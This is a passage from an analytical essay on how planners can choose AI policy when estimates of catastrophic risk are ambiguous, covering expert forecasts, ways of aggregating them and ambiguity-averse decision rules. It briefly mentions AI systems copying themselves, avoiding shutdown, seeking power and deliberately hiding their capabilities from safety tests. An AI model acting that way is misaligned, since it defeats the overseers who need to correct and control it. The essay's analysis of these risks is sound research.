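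Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. They would presumably accept the same proportional cut in the odds again and again if the number of lives rose enough each time. After about 1.4 million such cuts, the chance of saving anyone is one in a million. Someone who rejects the final gamble has to explain which step was a mistake. A planner with bounded utility can do so, because additional lives eventually add too little utility to justify the lower odds, but many people would find that hard to accept as a moral view.

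Phillips-Robins answers critics by arguing that extravagant claims deserve less belief. Suppose advocates claim a policy will save N lives. If the credibility of such claims falls as 1/N², multiplying N by ten cuts the expected value to a tenth, but if it falls only as 1/√N, the expected value roughly triples. The dividing line is 1/N, which corresponds to a tail index of 1, so the reply works only for someone who already thinks the tail is thin enough. Phillips-Robins also wants agencies to support any such calculation with a plausible argument in words.

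AI policy may be able to avoid the puzzle. The case for spending in Jones's AI safety paper does not require placing any value on future generations and, according to the Australian Treasury lecture, does not rely on the dismal theorem. It still depends on a disputed probability, but the break-even risk calculated earlier, about 2.4%, is large enough for forecasters to debate sensibly.

### Attempts to estimate the tail

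There is little direct evidence about AI losses. Trout and colleagues report an index of AI incidents built from public databases, court cases and company disclosures. The index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of AI use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time to support strong conclusions.

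A falling rate of incidents is weak evidence about how severe the worst ones are. Trout and colleagues think the most serious incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They recommend that insurers and risk modelers start building formal models of AI catastrophes.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate losses from disasters that have never happened and that analysts have not yet listed. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The teams then repeat the process with new stories. The method follows an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. In one of the AI stories,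 a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

Each story adds its yearly probability times its cost to the expected loss. If the underwriters give a $1 trillion disaster a one-in-1,000 chance each year, it adds $1 billion a year. Analysts who would have thought of that disaster unaided only 30% of the time would leave out $700 million a year on average.

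The proposal contains no data on AI losses, and it cannot show how fat the tail is. Any finite list of disasters with finite costs has a finite mean. The proofs also assume that the probability of very large losses falls at least exponentially fast as the losses grow, which rules out every Pareto distribution, even one with an index well above 1. The version that allows for underwriters' mistakes assumes that their errors average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have not occurred. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI might favor harmful actions that people have not imagined. In that case, the disasters missing from the list could be among the most likely.

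Another approach is to borrow a distribution from a similar technology. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, demonstrates this with a simulated delivery business that uses AI for tasks such as warehouse picking. The analyst starts with a distribution fitted to data from older warehouse machines, then adds a small chance of an extreme failure drawn from a fat-tailed distribution. Experts choose the chance of an extreme failure and the fatness of the tail until enough AI data are available.

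The second choice can make a large difference. The tail's shape parameter is 1 divided by the tail index. Raising the shape parameter from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average extreme failure ten times as large, and an expert would have little basis for choosing between those values.

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Perrier tries to derive the tail from theory. Perrier models an AI system that depends on some parameter, such as the computing power used to train it. The system causes no loss until that parameter passes a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a dangerous state. Perrier concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

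But the proof combines two incompatible assumptions. Under one, damage grows as the parameter moves further past the threshold. Losses then have a Pareto tail only if the parameter itself has a fat tail, which a bell curve does not. Under the other, damage is unlimited at the threshold and shrinks beyond it. This produces a Pareto tail from almost any smooth distribution of the parameter, but it is hard to see why an AI system would do less harm the further it went past the danger point. Perrier has no AI data to test either assumption.

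## Turning expert disagreement into a set of probabilities

With no past AI catastrophes to count, a planner who needs a value for p has to ask people for one. People in the field call such a guess their *p(doom)*. Axios pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that nobody has a scientific way to work it out. Growiec and Prettner list guesses ranging from 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, through about 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both warned about AI for years.

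A planner can average such numbers into a single p, as expected utility requires, or keep them separate in a *set of probabilities* containing every estimate the planner is unwilling to rule out. Either way, the planner has to decide whose estimates count and what they are estimates of.

### A tournament and an attempt to settle it

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports on a tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, along with *superforecasters*, who have an excellent record on questions that resolve within a few years. Participants argued in teams and could earn money by persuading one another.

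The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. Estimates differed even more within each group than between the two medians, and few people changed their minds. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

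The institute then brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts for eight weeks in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI.

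Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group started from the fact that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones when it arrived.

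The institute has newer figures from a regular panel of experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe of that size at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.1%. Different people answered in 2022 and 2026, but these figures don't suggest that expert estimates have risen.

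People who work on existential risk are far more worried. In February 2026, 59 of them gave estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, ranging from 5% to 95% with a median of 25%. Many presumably chose the work because they were already worried, so their median is a poor guide to what a neutral person would conclude from the evidence. But Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about safety research may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it.

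### What the question does to the answer

The tournament's organizers also asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but less than one in ten million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Because they changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the results don't show how much of the drop came from the examples.

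Many polls describe risk in words rather than numbers, so a planner cannot use the answers to calculate expected payoffs. For example, about two-thirds of respondents in a September 2026 American poll saw a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by the same year was between 1% and 5%, depending on the speed of progress. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but a loss of $100 billion was again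 enough to count as one.

In the three-policy example, "dangerous" means that Continue would lose everything, so forecasts of existential catastrophe are the closest match. But the planner needs the chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, while most forecasters give the chance after allowing for what governments may do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that everyone is sure humanity would deflect. The forecast risk is about zero, but the asteroid still has to be deflected. The three participants who became less worried because politicians had taken notice were making this kind of forecast, so their lower numbers are a poor argument for politicians to relax.

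### Averaging the estimates

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses the two groups' starting medians, 0.1% and 25%, to show how far apart experts are. He notes that the second is 250 times the first. Their arithmetic mean is 12.55%.

Many forecasters prefer the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, they convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the square root (for two forecasts) and convert the result back:

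√(0.001/0.999 × 0.25/0.75) ≈ 0.0183, which is a probability of about 1.8%

The forecasting team Samotsvety (2024) combined estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical disaster into 2.6%, which is what this method gives. The arithmetic mean is 4.3%.

Continue has a higher value than Staged whether the planner combines the 0.1% and 25% estimates with an arithmetic mean or a geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean gives a probability of 12.55%, at which Continue is worth 113.7 and Staged 112.5. The geometric mean gives 1.8%, at which they are worth 127.7 and 118.9. Both calculations give the two groups equal weight. The planner would switch to Staged if the worried group's weight rose to 57% under the arithmetic mean, or to 88% under the geometric mean.

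If a planner thinks one of the two groups has the right number but can't tell which, the laws of probability favor the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the planner averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a safety test gives a result four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The geometric mean is then 6.8% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, averaging first gives 36.5%, which favors Pause, and updating each group first gives 28.8%, which favors Staged. The planner can remove this discrepancy by also shifting weight toward the worried group, which had considered such a result more likely. Both orders then give 36.5%.

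A serious drawback of the geometric mean is that it is sensitive to tiny numbers. If the skeptics had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. If they had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero however worried everyone else was.

Even the choice between a median and a mean can change which policy is favored. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, which favors Continue, and their mean was 16.2%, which favors Staged.

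The best argument for averaging is that it tends to improve accuracy. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 resolved tournament questions, on topics such as AI benchmarks and the cost of hydrogen. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual mistakes partly cancel, so a planner who picks a favorite expert will usually do worse. If all the experts share a bias, though, averaging preserves it.

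Averaging also discards the disagreement, which ambiguity-averse decision rules require as an input. A planner given only the figure 12.55% cannot tell that neither group's median was close to it.

### Forecasts made of uncertain steps

Some forecasters divide the path to catastrophe into stages. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six, including whether it is hard to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and whether misbehaving systems would gain enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying the probabilities of the six stages gives the chance of catastrophe.

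An entrant in an essay competition on AI risk asked 42 people for probabilities of this kind. Ignoring the spread in their answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The entrant then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by drawing one person's answer at random for each stage of each forecast. The geometric mean of the odds across these forecasts was only 1.6%, and about half of them put the risk below 3%. The essay concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

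The number falls because a product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them, however high the others are. If two stages are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Its median is 9%, but its mean is 25%, the same as the product of the two average probabilities.

An expected-utility planner needs the mean, so the spread alone is no reason to replace 18.7% with 1.6%. In the essay's simulations, the arithmetic mean stayed close to the 15% that the competition's sponsor started from. The typical value was low, but a few cases were very dangerous, and about 5% of the simulated forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. This is a good reason to find out which case is real, as the essay also argues.

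The random draws also treat the stages as unrelated. Someone who thinks AI is hard to align probably also thinks a misaligned AI would be hard to contain. If the probabilities of the two stages in the small example are always both low or both high, their product is either 1% or 81%, and its mean rises from 25% to 41%.

### Deciding which estimates to keep

If a planner keeps every published estimate instead of averaging them, the resulting set runs from 0% to almost 100%. That range rules out practically nothing, and a single extreme forecaster can determine either end. Most planners would therefore trim the set, and how they trim it largely determines which policies they still consider.

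| Estimates kept | Lowest | Highest | Policies with the highest expected utility somewhere in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published guesses | 0% | almost 100% | Continue, Staged, Pause |
| Middle 90% of tournament experts and superforecasters, leaving out those who answered zero | 0.0001% | 37% | Continue, Staged, Pause |
| Starting medians of the skeptical and worried groups | 0.1% | 25% | Continue, Staged |
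| Middle half of the tournament's AI experts | 0.25% | 12% | Continue |

From here on, the three-policy example uses the range from 0.1% to 25% instead of the two forecasts of 5% and 35%. At 0.1%, Continue is best, with 129.9 against 119.9 for Staged. At 25%, Staged is best, with 105 against 100 for Pause and 97.5 for Continue.

The range is useful because both ends are the considered views of groups who had studied the subject, and it does not depend on any one person. But it is not a confidence interval, because Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people who disagreed, with only 11 on each side. The range also leaves out each person's uncertainty about their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the total variation across all its AI questions, and disagreement between experts accounted for the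 rest.

So far, the planner can't narrow the range by giving more weight to forecasters with better track records. On the tournament questions that have been resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts had almost identical scores overall.

The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. They had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. But the skeptics in the 2023 project already expected AI to surpass humans this century, so being wrong about the speed of progress does not show that they were wrong about whether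 it would kill everyone.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn thinks the trouble starts with asking for a probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

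Lohn draws on a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory, in which 1/6 is the *Belief* in a star and 4/6 is its *Plausibility*. An expert can express both in a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

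Lohn shows that the two groups could hold the same Belief in an AI catastrophe despite their different probabilities. The worried group's 25% could come from the triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], and the skeptics' 0.1% from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both groups would then see equally little direct evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it, with a Plausibility of 99.9% for the worried group and 50% for the skeptics. Lohn made up these triplets to illustrate the idea, and had found no one who had applied it to AI risk.

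Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which assumes that the expert's ignorance would divide in the same proportions as the expert's knowledge. That is a strong assumption when ignorance is 99.8% of the total. Dividing the ignorance evenly would raise the worried group's 25% to about 50%. Lohn describes his formula as equivalent to an even prior, but for the die an even division gives 5/12, while the formula gives 1/3.

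The method also lets a planner discount an expert without reversing their opinion. If an expert with the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0] is only 30% reliable, the planner multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, giving [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Belief falls from 20% to 6% and Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%, so the range widens as the planner's trust in the experts falls.

Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to safety. Multiplying their weights gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, giving catastrophe a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility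 of 32%. If the experts had assigned the rest to ignorance instead of safety, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

The rules give very different results when applied to 0.1% and 25%, again with no ignorance. (Lohn does not do this calculation.) Dempster's rule gives 0.03%, below even the skeptics' figure, because it treats any forecast under 50% as independent evidence of safety. That makes little sense for experts who have mostly read the same research, and Lohn recommends a version of geometric averaging for such cases. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.03% and a Plausibility of 25.1%, almost the same range as keeping both medians.

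Lohn warns against always treating Belief and Plausibility as the limits of a probability, especially when experts conflict. He also admits that the rules can produce strange results and that the inputs are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

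### Whether governments should use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can justify a number by pointing to similar past events or by deriving it from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. For extinction by AI, there are no similar events and no such theory.

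The remaining way to judge a forecast is by the forecaster's record, which is nearly useless for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. Someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them more than a guess as justification.

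They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. But a government still has to do something, and continuing at full speed amounts to acting as if p were below 1/7. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced development. With the payoffs used here, that implies a p above 1/7 (14.3%), well over the 5% median from 2023. The researchers may have become more worried, or they may value the outcomes differently.

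Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay answered that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. The three-policy example supports this objection. Requiring a policy to be worthwhile at negligible risk means judging it at p = 0, where Staged does 10 units worse than Continue, but at 25% it does 7.5 units better. Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event.

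Their criticism applies more strongly to a single number than to a range, but it still partly applies to the range. The 25% at the top is also a guess, and a cautious rule may give it a lot of influence. A planner should at least check whether the decision would change if the top were 12% or 37%.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would worry more if a group found such abilities, and the worried participants would worry less if none did. Yet learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

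In their illustration of a highly informative question, a worried participant who starts at 25% would fall to 6.2% after one answer and rise to 29.7% after the other. In the three-policy example, the first answer moves that person from Staged to Continue, and the second leaves them at Staged. A skeptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.4% or 0.4% and would choose Continue either way.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from most advances in its abilities.

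Faster progress should still shift some estimates, since the 2026 panel's median was five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, and there are signs of faster progress. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

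But Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' long-run economic forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. The same seems to be true of forecasts of catastrophe, since both groups in the 2023 project expected very capable AI this century. To narrow the range, researchers would need evidence about how such systems behave when they are able to do serious harm, and about how well society responds. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, so a government choosing among the three policies today would have to decide without the results.

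## Choosing with aversion to ambiguity

A planner who keeps the whole range from 0.1% to 25% still has to pick one policy. Averaging the two ends gives 12.55%, which favors Continue by about one unit. Several other rules give more weight to whichever estimate is worse for the policy being judged. Economists developed these rules in response to a thought experiment about colored balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

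In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Anyone who correctly bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn wins $100. Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but they would rather draw from the 50–50 urn.

No single set of probabilities can explain this. Someone who prefers the 50–50 urn when betting on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the other urn. If they also prefer it when betting on black, they must think the same of black, but then the two chances add up to less than 100%.

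Another version tests Savage's sure-thing principle directly. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, again in an unknown mix.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People often prefer to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Adding yellow improves both bets in the same way, so by the sure-thing principle it should not reverse their choice.

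Ellsberg pointed out the inconsistency to people and found that many sensible ones stuck to their answers. One of them was Savage, and Ellsberg admitted he was reluctant to test him again. Ellsberg concluded that people care about the quality of their information as well as the odds. He suggested that wide disagreement in people's expectations is one sign of high ambiguity, and expectations about AI do differ widely.

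People don't always avoid ambiguity, and when they do, that doesn't show that they should. *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2017) cites a review of experiments which found that aversion is most common when people have a moderate chance of a gain. When they face losses or small probabilities, they typically seek ambiguity. An AI catastrophe is a loss, and many forecasters give it a small probability, so the experiments are weak support for caution about AI.

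Heal and Millner (2017) make a better argument, based on what the planner knows, in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*. They object that Savage's theory treats an arbitrary guess the same way as a well-measured frequency, and they think a policy analyst should be able to distinguish the two.

### Judging each policy by its least favorable probability

The best-known rule of this kind is *maxmin expected utility*. For each action a, the planner calculates expected utility under every probability in a set C and keeps only the lowest result:

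V(a) = min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

The planner then picks the action with the highest V.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, derived this rule from conditions on choices, as Savage had done for expected utility. They replaced the sure-thing principle with a weaker condition, *certainty-independence*. Under this condition, a planner who prefers one option to another should keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with an option that has a fixed payoff. Pause has a payoff of 100 in every case, so a planner who prefers Staged to Continue should also prefer a coin flip between Staged and Pause to a coin flip between Continue and Pause.

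The condition doesn't cover mixtures with options whose payoffs vary, because mixing in such an option can provide a hedge. In the three-color urn, either a bet on black or a bet on yellow might have no chance of winning. But someone who flips a coin to choose between the two colors has a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the urn holds. Under uncertainty aversion, another of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, a planner who is indifferent between two options considers any mixture of them at least as good as either one.

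In the three-policy example, Continue and Staged both lose value as p rises, so 25% is the least favorable probability for both. At that probability, Continue is worth 97.5, Staged 105 and Pause 100. The planner chooses Staged, although Continue was the best policy under the average forecast. This rule is still less cautious than maximin, which doesn't use probabilities and would choose Pause.

Only the top of the range affects this result. The skeptics could raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% and the planner would still make the same choice. If the top were 12%, the planner would choose Continue (114.4, against 112.8 for Staged), and if it were 37%, Pause (100, against 97.8 for Staged). The policy therefore depends on which pessimists are taken seriously. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't help with that decision, since it shows only that a planner who meets the conditions acts as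 if using some set of probabilities, not that the set should match what experts have published.

With these payoffs, the planner also makes the same choices as an expected-utility planner who believes p is 25%. Their choices would differ if the policies did worst at different values of p, for instance if a pause did worst when AI was safe.

### Giving some weight to the best case

Some planners may find it odd to ignore good news completely. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. The same idea works with a set of probabilities. The planner gives a weight w to an action's lowest expected utility and 1 − w to its highest:

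V(a) = w × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − w) × (highest expected utility)

Continue is worth between 97.5 and 129.9 over the range, and Staged between 105 and 119.9. They tie when w is about 57%, and the planner chooses Staged above that and Continue below it. The planner never chooses Pause, because Staged is worth more even in its worst case.

Under ordinary averaging, the worried group's forecast needed the same 57% weight for Staged to win. The weights match because each policy's value is linear in p, and both policies do worst when p is 25% and best when it is 0.1%. The rule therefore amounts here to averaging the forecasts with unequal weights. The planner can't determine w from evidence about AI, because w describes the planner's attitude to ambiguity.

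### Smooth ambiguity aversion

The rules so far use only the two ends of the range. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed one in 2005 that uses every estimate in it. The planner gives each estimate i a weight μ_i for how credible it is, calculates an action's expected utility EU_i under that estimate, and then adds up

V(a) = Σ μ_i φ(EU_i)

The function φ is increasing. If it is linear, the rule is the same as averaging the forecasts. If it is concave, a fall in expected utility under one forecast counts for more than an equal rise under another, so the planner dislikes policies whose value depends heavily on which expert is right. This is ordinary risk aversion applied to disagreement between forecasts.

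Suppose the planner gives 0.1% and 25% equal weight and uses φ(x) = −exp(−αx), where a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. The table shows each policy's score in units of welfare, as the certain payoff the planner would consider equally good.

| α | Continue | Staged | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no aversion) | 113.7 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 112.4 | 112.2 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 111.1 | 111.9 | 100 |
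| 0.1 | 104.0 | 109.9 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 97.5 | 105 | 100 |

The choice switches from Continue to Staged when α is about 0.012. As α grows without limit, the results approach those of maxmin expected utility.

At α = 0.02, Continue has a value of 111.1, compared with its average of 113.7. The planner would therefore give up 2.6 units, or a little over 2%, to replace the disagreement with an agreed p of 12.55%. This aversion to ambiguity is fairly mild, but it changes the decision because Continue's lead was so small. The value 0.02 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, since if every payoff doubled, α would have to halve to leave the choices unchanged.

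The smooth rule separates what the planner believes (the weights) from how much the planner dislikes disagreement (φ). Under maxmin, a wide set could reflect either ignorance or caution. The separation requires the planner to say how likely each expert is to be right, and a planner who could do that with confidence would have little reason to worry about ambiguity. Millner, Dietz and Heal use the smooth rule in *Ambiguity and climate policy* but admit they are uneasy about it. They ask whether a planner who is also unsure of the weights needs another set of weights for those, and so on forever.

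### When aversion reduces precaution

Aversion to ambiguity made the planner more careful in the example, but it doesn't always do so. Millner and colleagues worked out a condition that predicts whether it leads to larger or smaller cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Suppose the planner has several climate models and calculates expected utility under each. If extra cuts always do the most good under the models that predict the worst outcomes, they narrow the differences in expected utility between models, and a more ambiguity-averse planner cuts more. If extra cuts do the most good under the models that predict the best outcomes, they widen those differences, and a more ambiguity-averse planner cuts less.

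Over the range of p, expected utility varies by 32.4 units for Continue, 14.9 for Staged and 0 for Pause, so the disagreement narrows with each step towards caution. But this assumes that everyone knows how well the tests work.

Suppose instead that everyone agrees p is 20% but nobody knows how much the tests under Staged would save. If AI is dangerous, Staged might yield anything from 20 to 100, with a central estimate of 60. An expected-utility planner who trusts the central estimate still chooses Staged, which is worth 108 against 104 for Continue. A maxmin planner values Staged at 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 20 = 100 and so chooses Continue. Aversion to ambiguity leads this planner to skip the tests and go at full speed, because only the benefit of testing is in doubt.

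If p could also be as high as 25%, the same planner would value Staged at 95 and Continue at 97.5, and would choose Pause. Small changes in what is uncertain can thus determine whether aversion to ambiguity leads to more or less caution.

Jones's simulation of safety spending let the share of extinction risk that money can remove fall as low as zero. A maxmin planner who considered that whole range would spend nothing, however high the extinction risk, because in the worst case the money buys no safety. Anyone who uses worst-case reasoning to argue for safety spending therefore needs some evidence that the spending works.

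A version of this problem arises in insurance economics, where aversion to ambiguity can weaken the case for a measure even when its effect is known. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, distinguish *self-insurance*, which reduces the loss from an accident, from *self-protection*, which makes the accident less likely. For AI, stockpiling medicines against an engineered virus would be self-insurance, and screening a model before release would be self-protection. The paper uses the smooth rule and assumes that only the probability of the accident is ambiguous.

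Self-insurance becomes more attractive as aversion to ambiguity rises, because it helps when the accident happens and so is most valuable under the estimates that make an accident likely. Self-protection can become less attractive. Suppose it lowers the probability of an accident by the same amount under every estimate. Its benefit is then the same whichever estimate is right. But people pay for it whether or not the accident happens, and the payment hurts more if the accident has made them poor. An averse planner gives extra weight to the estimates that make an accident likely, and so is willing to pay less.

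With only two outcomes, the most a planner would pay for a small reduction in the probability, per unit of probability removed, is

[u(w) − u(l)] / [q u′(l) + (1 − q) u′(w)]

Here w is wealth without the accident, l is wealth after it, u′ is marginal utility, and q is the probability of an accident after the planner has shifted weight toward the worse estimates. Aversion raises q, which raises the denominator. For example, take logarithmic utility and an accident that cuts wealth from 10 to 1. If aversion raises q from 12.55% to 20%, the planner's willingness to pay to remove one percentage point of risk falls from 1.1% of pre-accident wealth to 0.8%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

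This effect is absent from the three-policy example, where the costs are already in units of utility. It would also be small for any measure that costs little compared with what people would have left after a disaster. But it gets worse if the measure adds ambiguity by working well under the optimistic estimates and badly under the pessimistic ones. Safety tests might do this if they catch ordinary faults but miss a system that deliberately hides what it can do.

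Alary and colleagues also report an opposite result by Arthur Snow. In Snow's model, effort cuts the probability of an accident by the same proportion under every estimate. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk lowers a 25% probability to 22.5%, but a 0.1% probability only to 0.09%. The absolute reduction is largest under the highest estimate, so greater aversion to ambiguity leads to more spending. An analyst therefore needs to know which kind of measure is being considered before using ambiguity as an argument for it.

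### How much difference aversion makes

Even when ambiguity aversion favors caution, the effect may be small. Millner and colleagues tested this with DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They took 20 published estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, weighted them equally, and valued a policy of limiting carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level. Without ambiguity aversion, the policy was worth as much as a permanent 0.63% rise in consumption. With aversion set at five times the level they considered representative, it was worth as much as a 0.76% rise.

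They then replaced the standard DICE damage estimates, in which 5°C of warming costs 6.5% of world output, with an alternative based on Weitzman's work. In the alternative, the same warming costs 25%, and damage rises steeply beyond 5°C. This made the policy much more valuable, and ambiguity aversion added far more to its value than before. With logarithmic utility, however, ambiguity aversion made no difference under either damage function.

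The 20 estimates were the same both times, but the disagreement between them mattered to a different degree for welfare. Heal and Millner mention another climate model, with tipping points at unknown temperatures, in which ambiguity aversion raised the best carbon tax only a little. For AI, the payoffs in the dangerous case probably matter as much as the width of the range of p. If a disaster under Continue left 50 units instead of 0, and the other payoffs stayed the same, Continue would be worth 110 at p = 25% and would beat Staged even under maxmin.

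### Opposite advice from the same ambiguity

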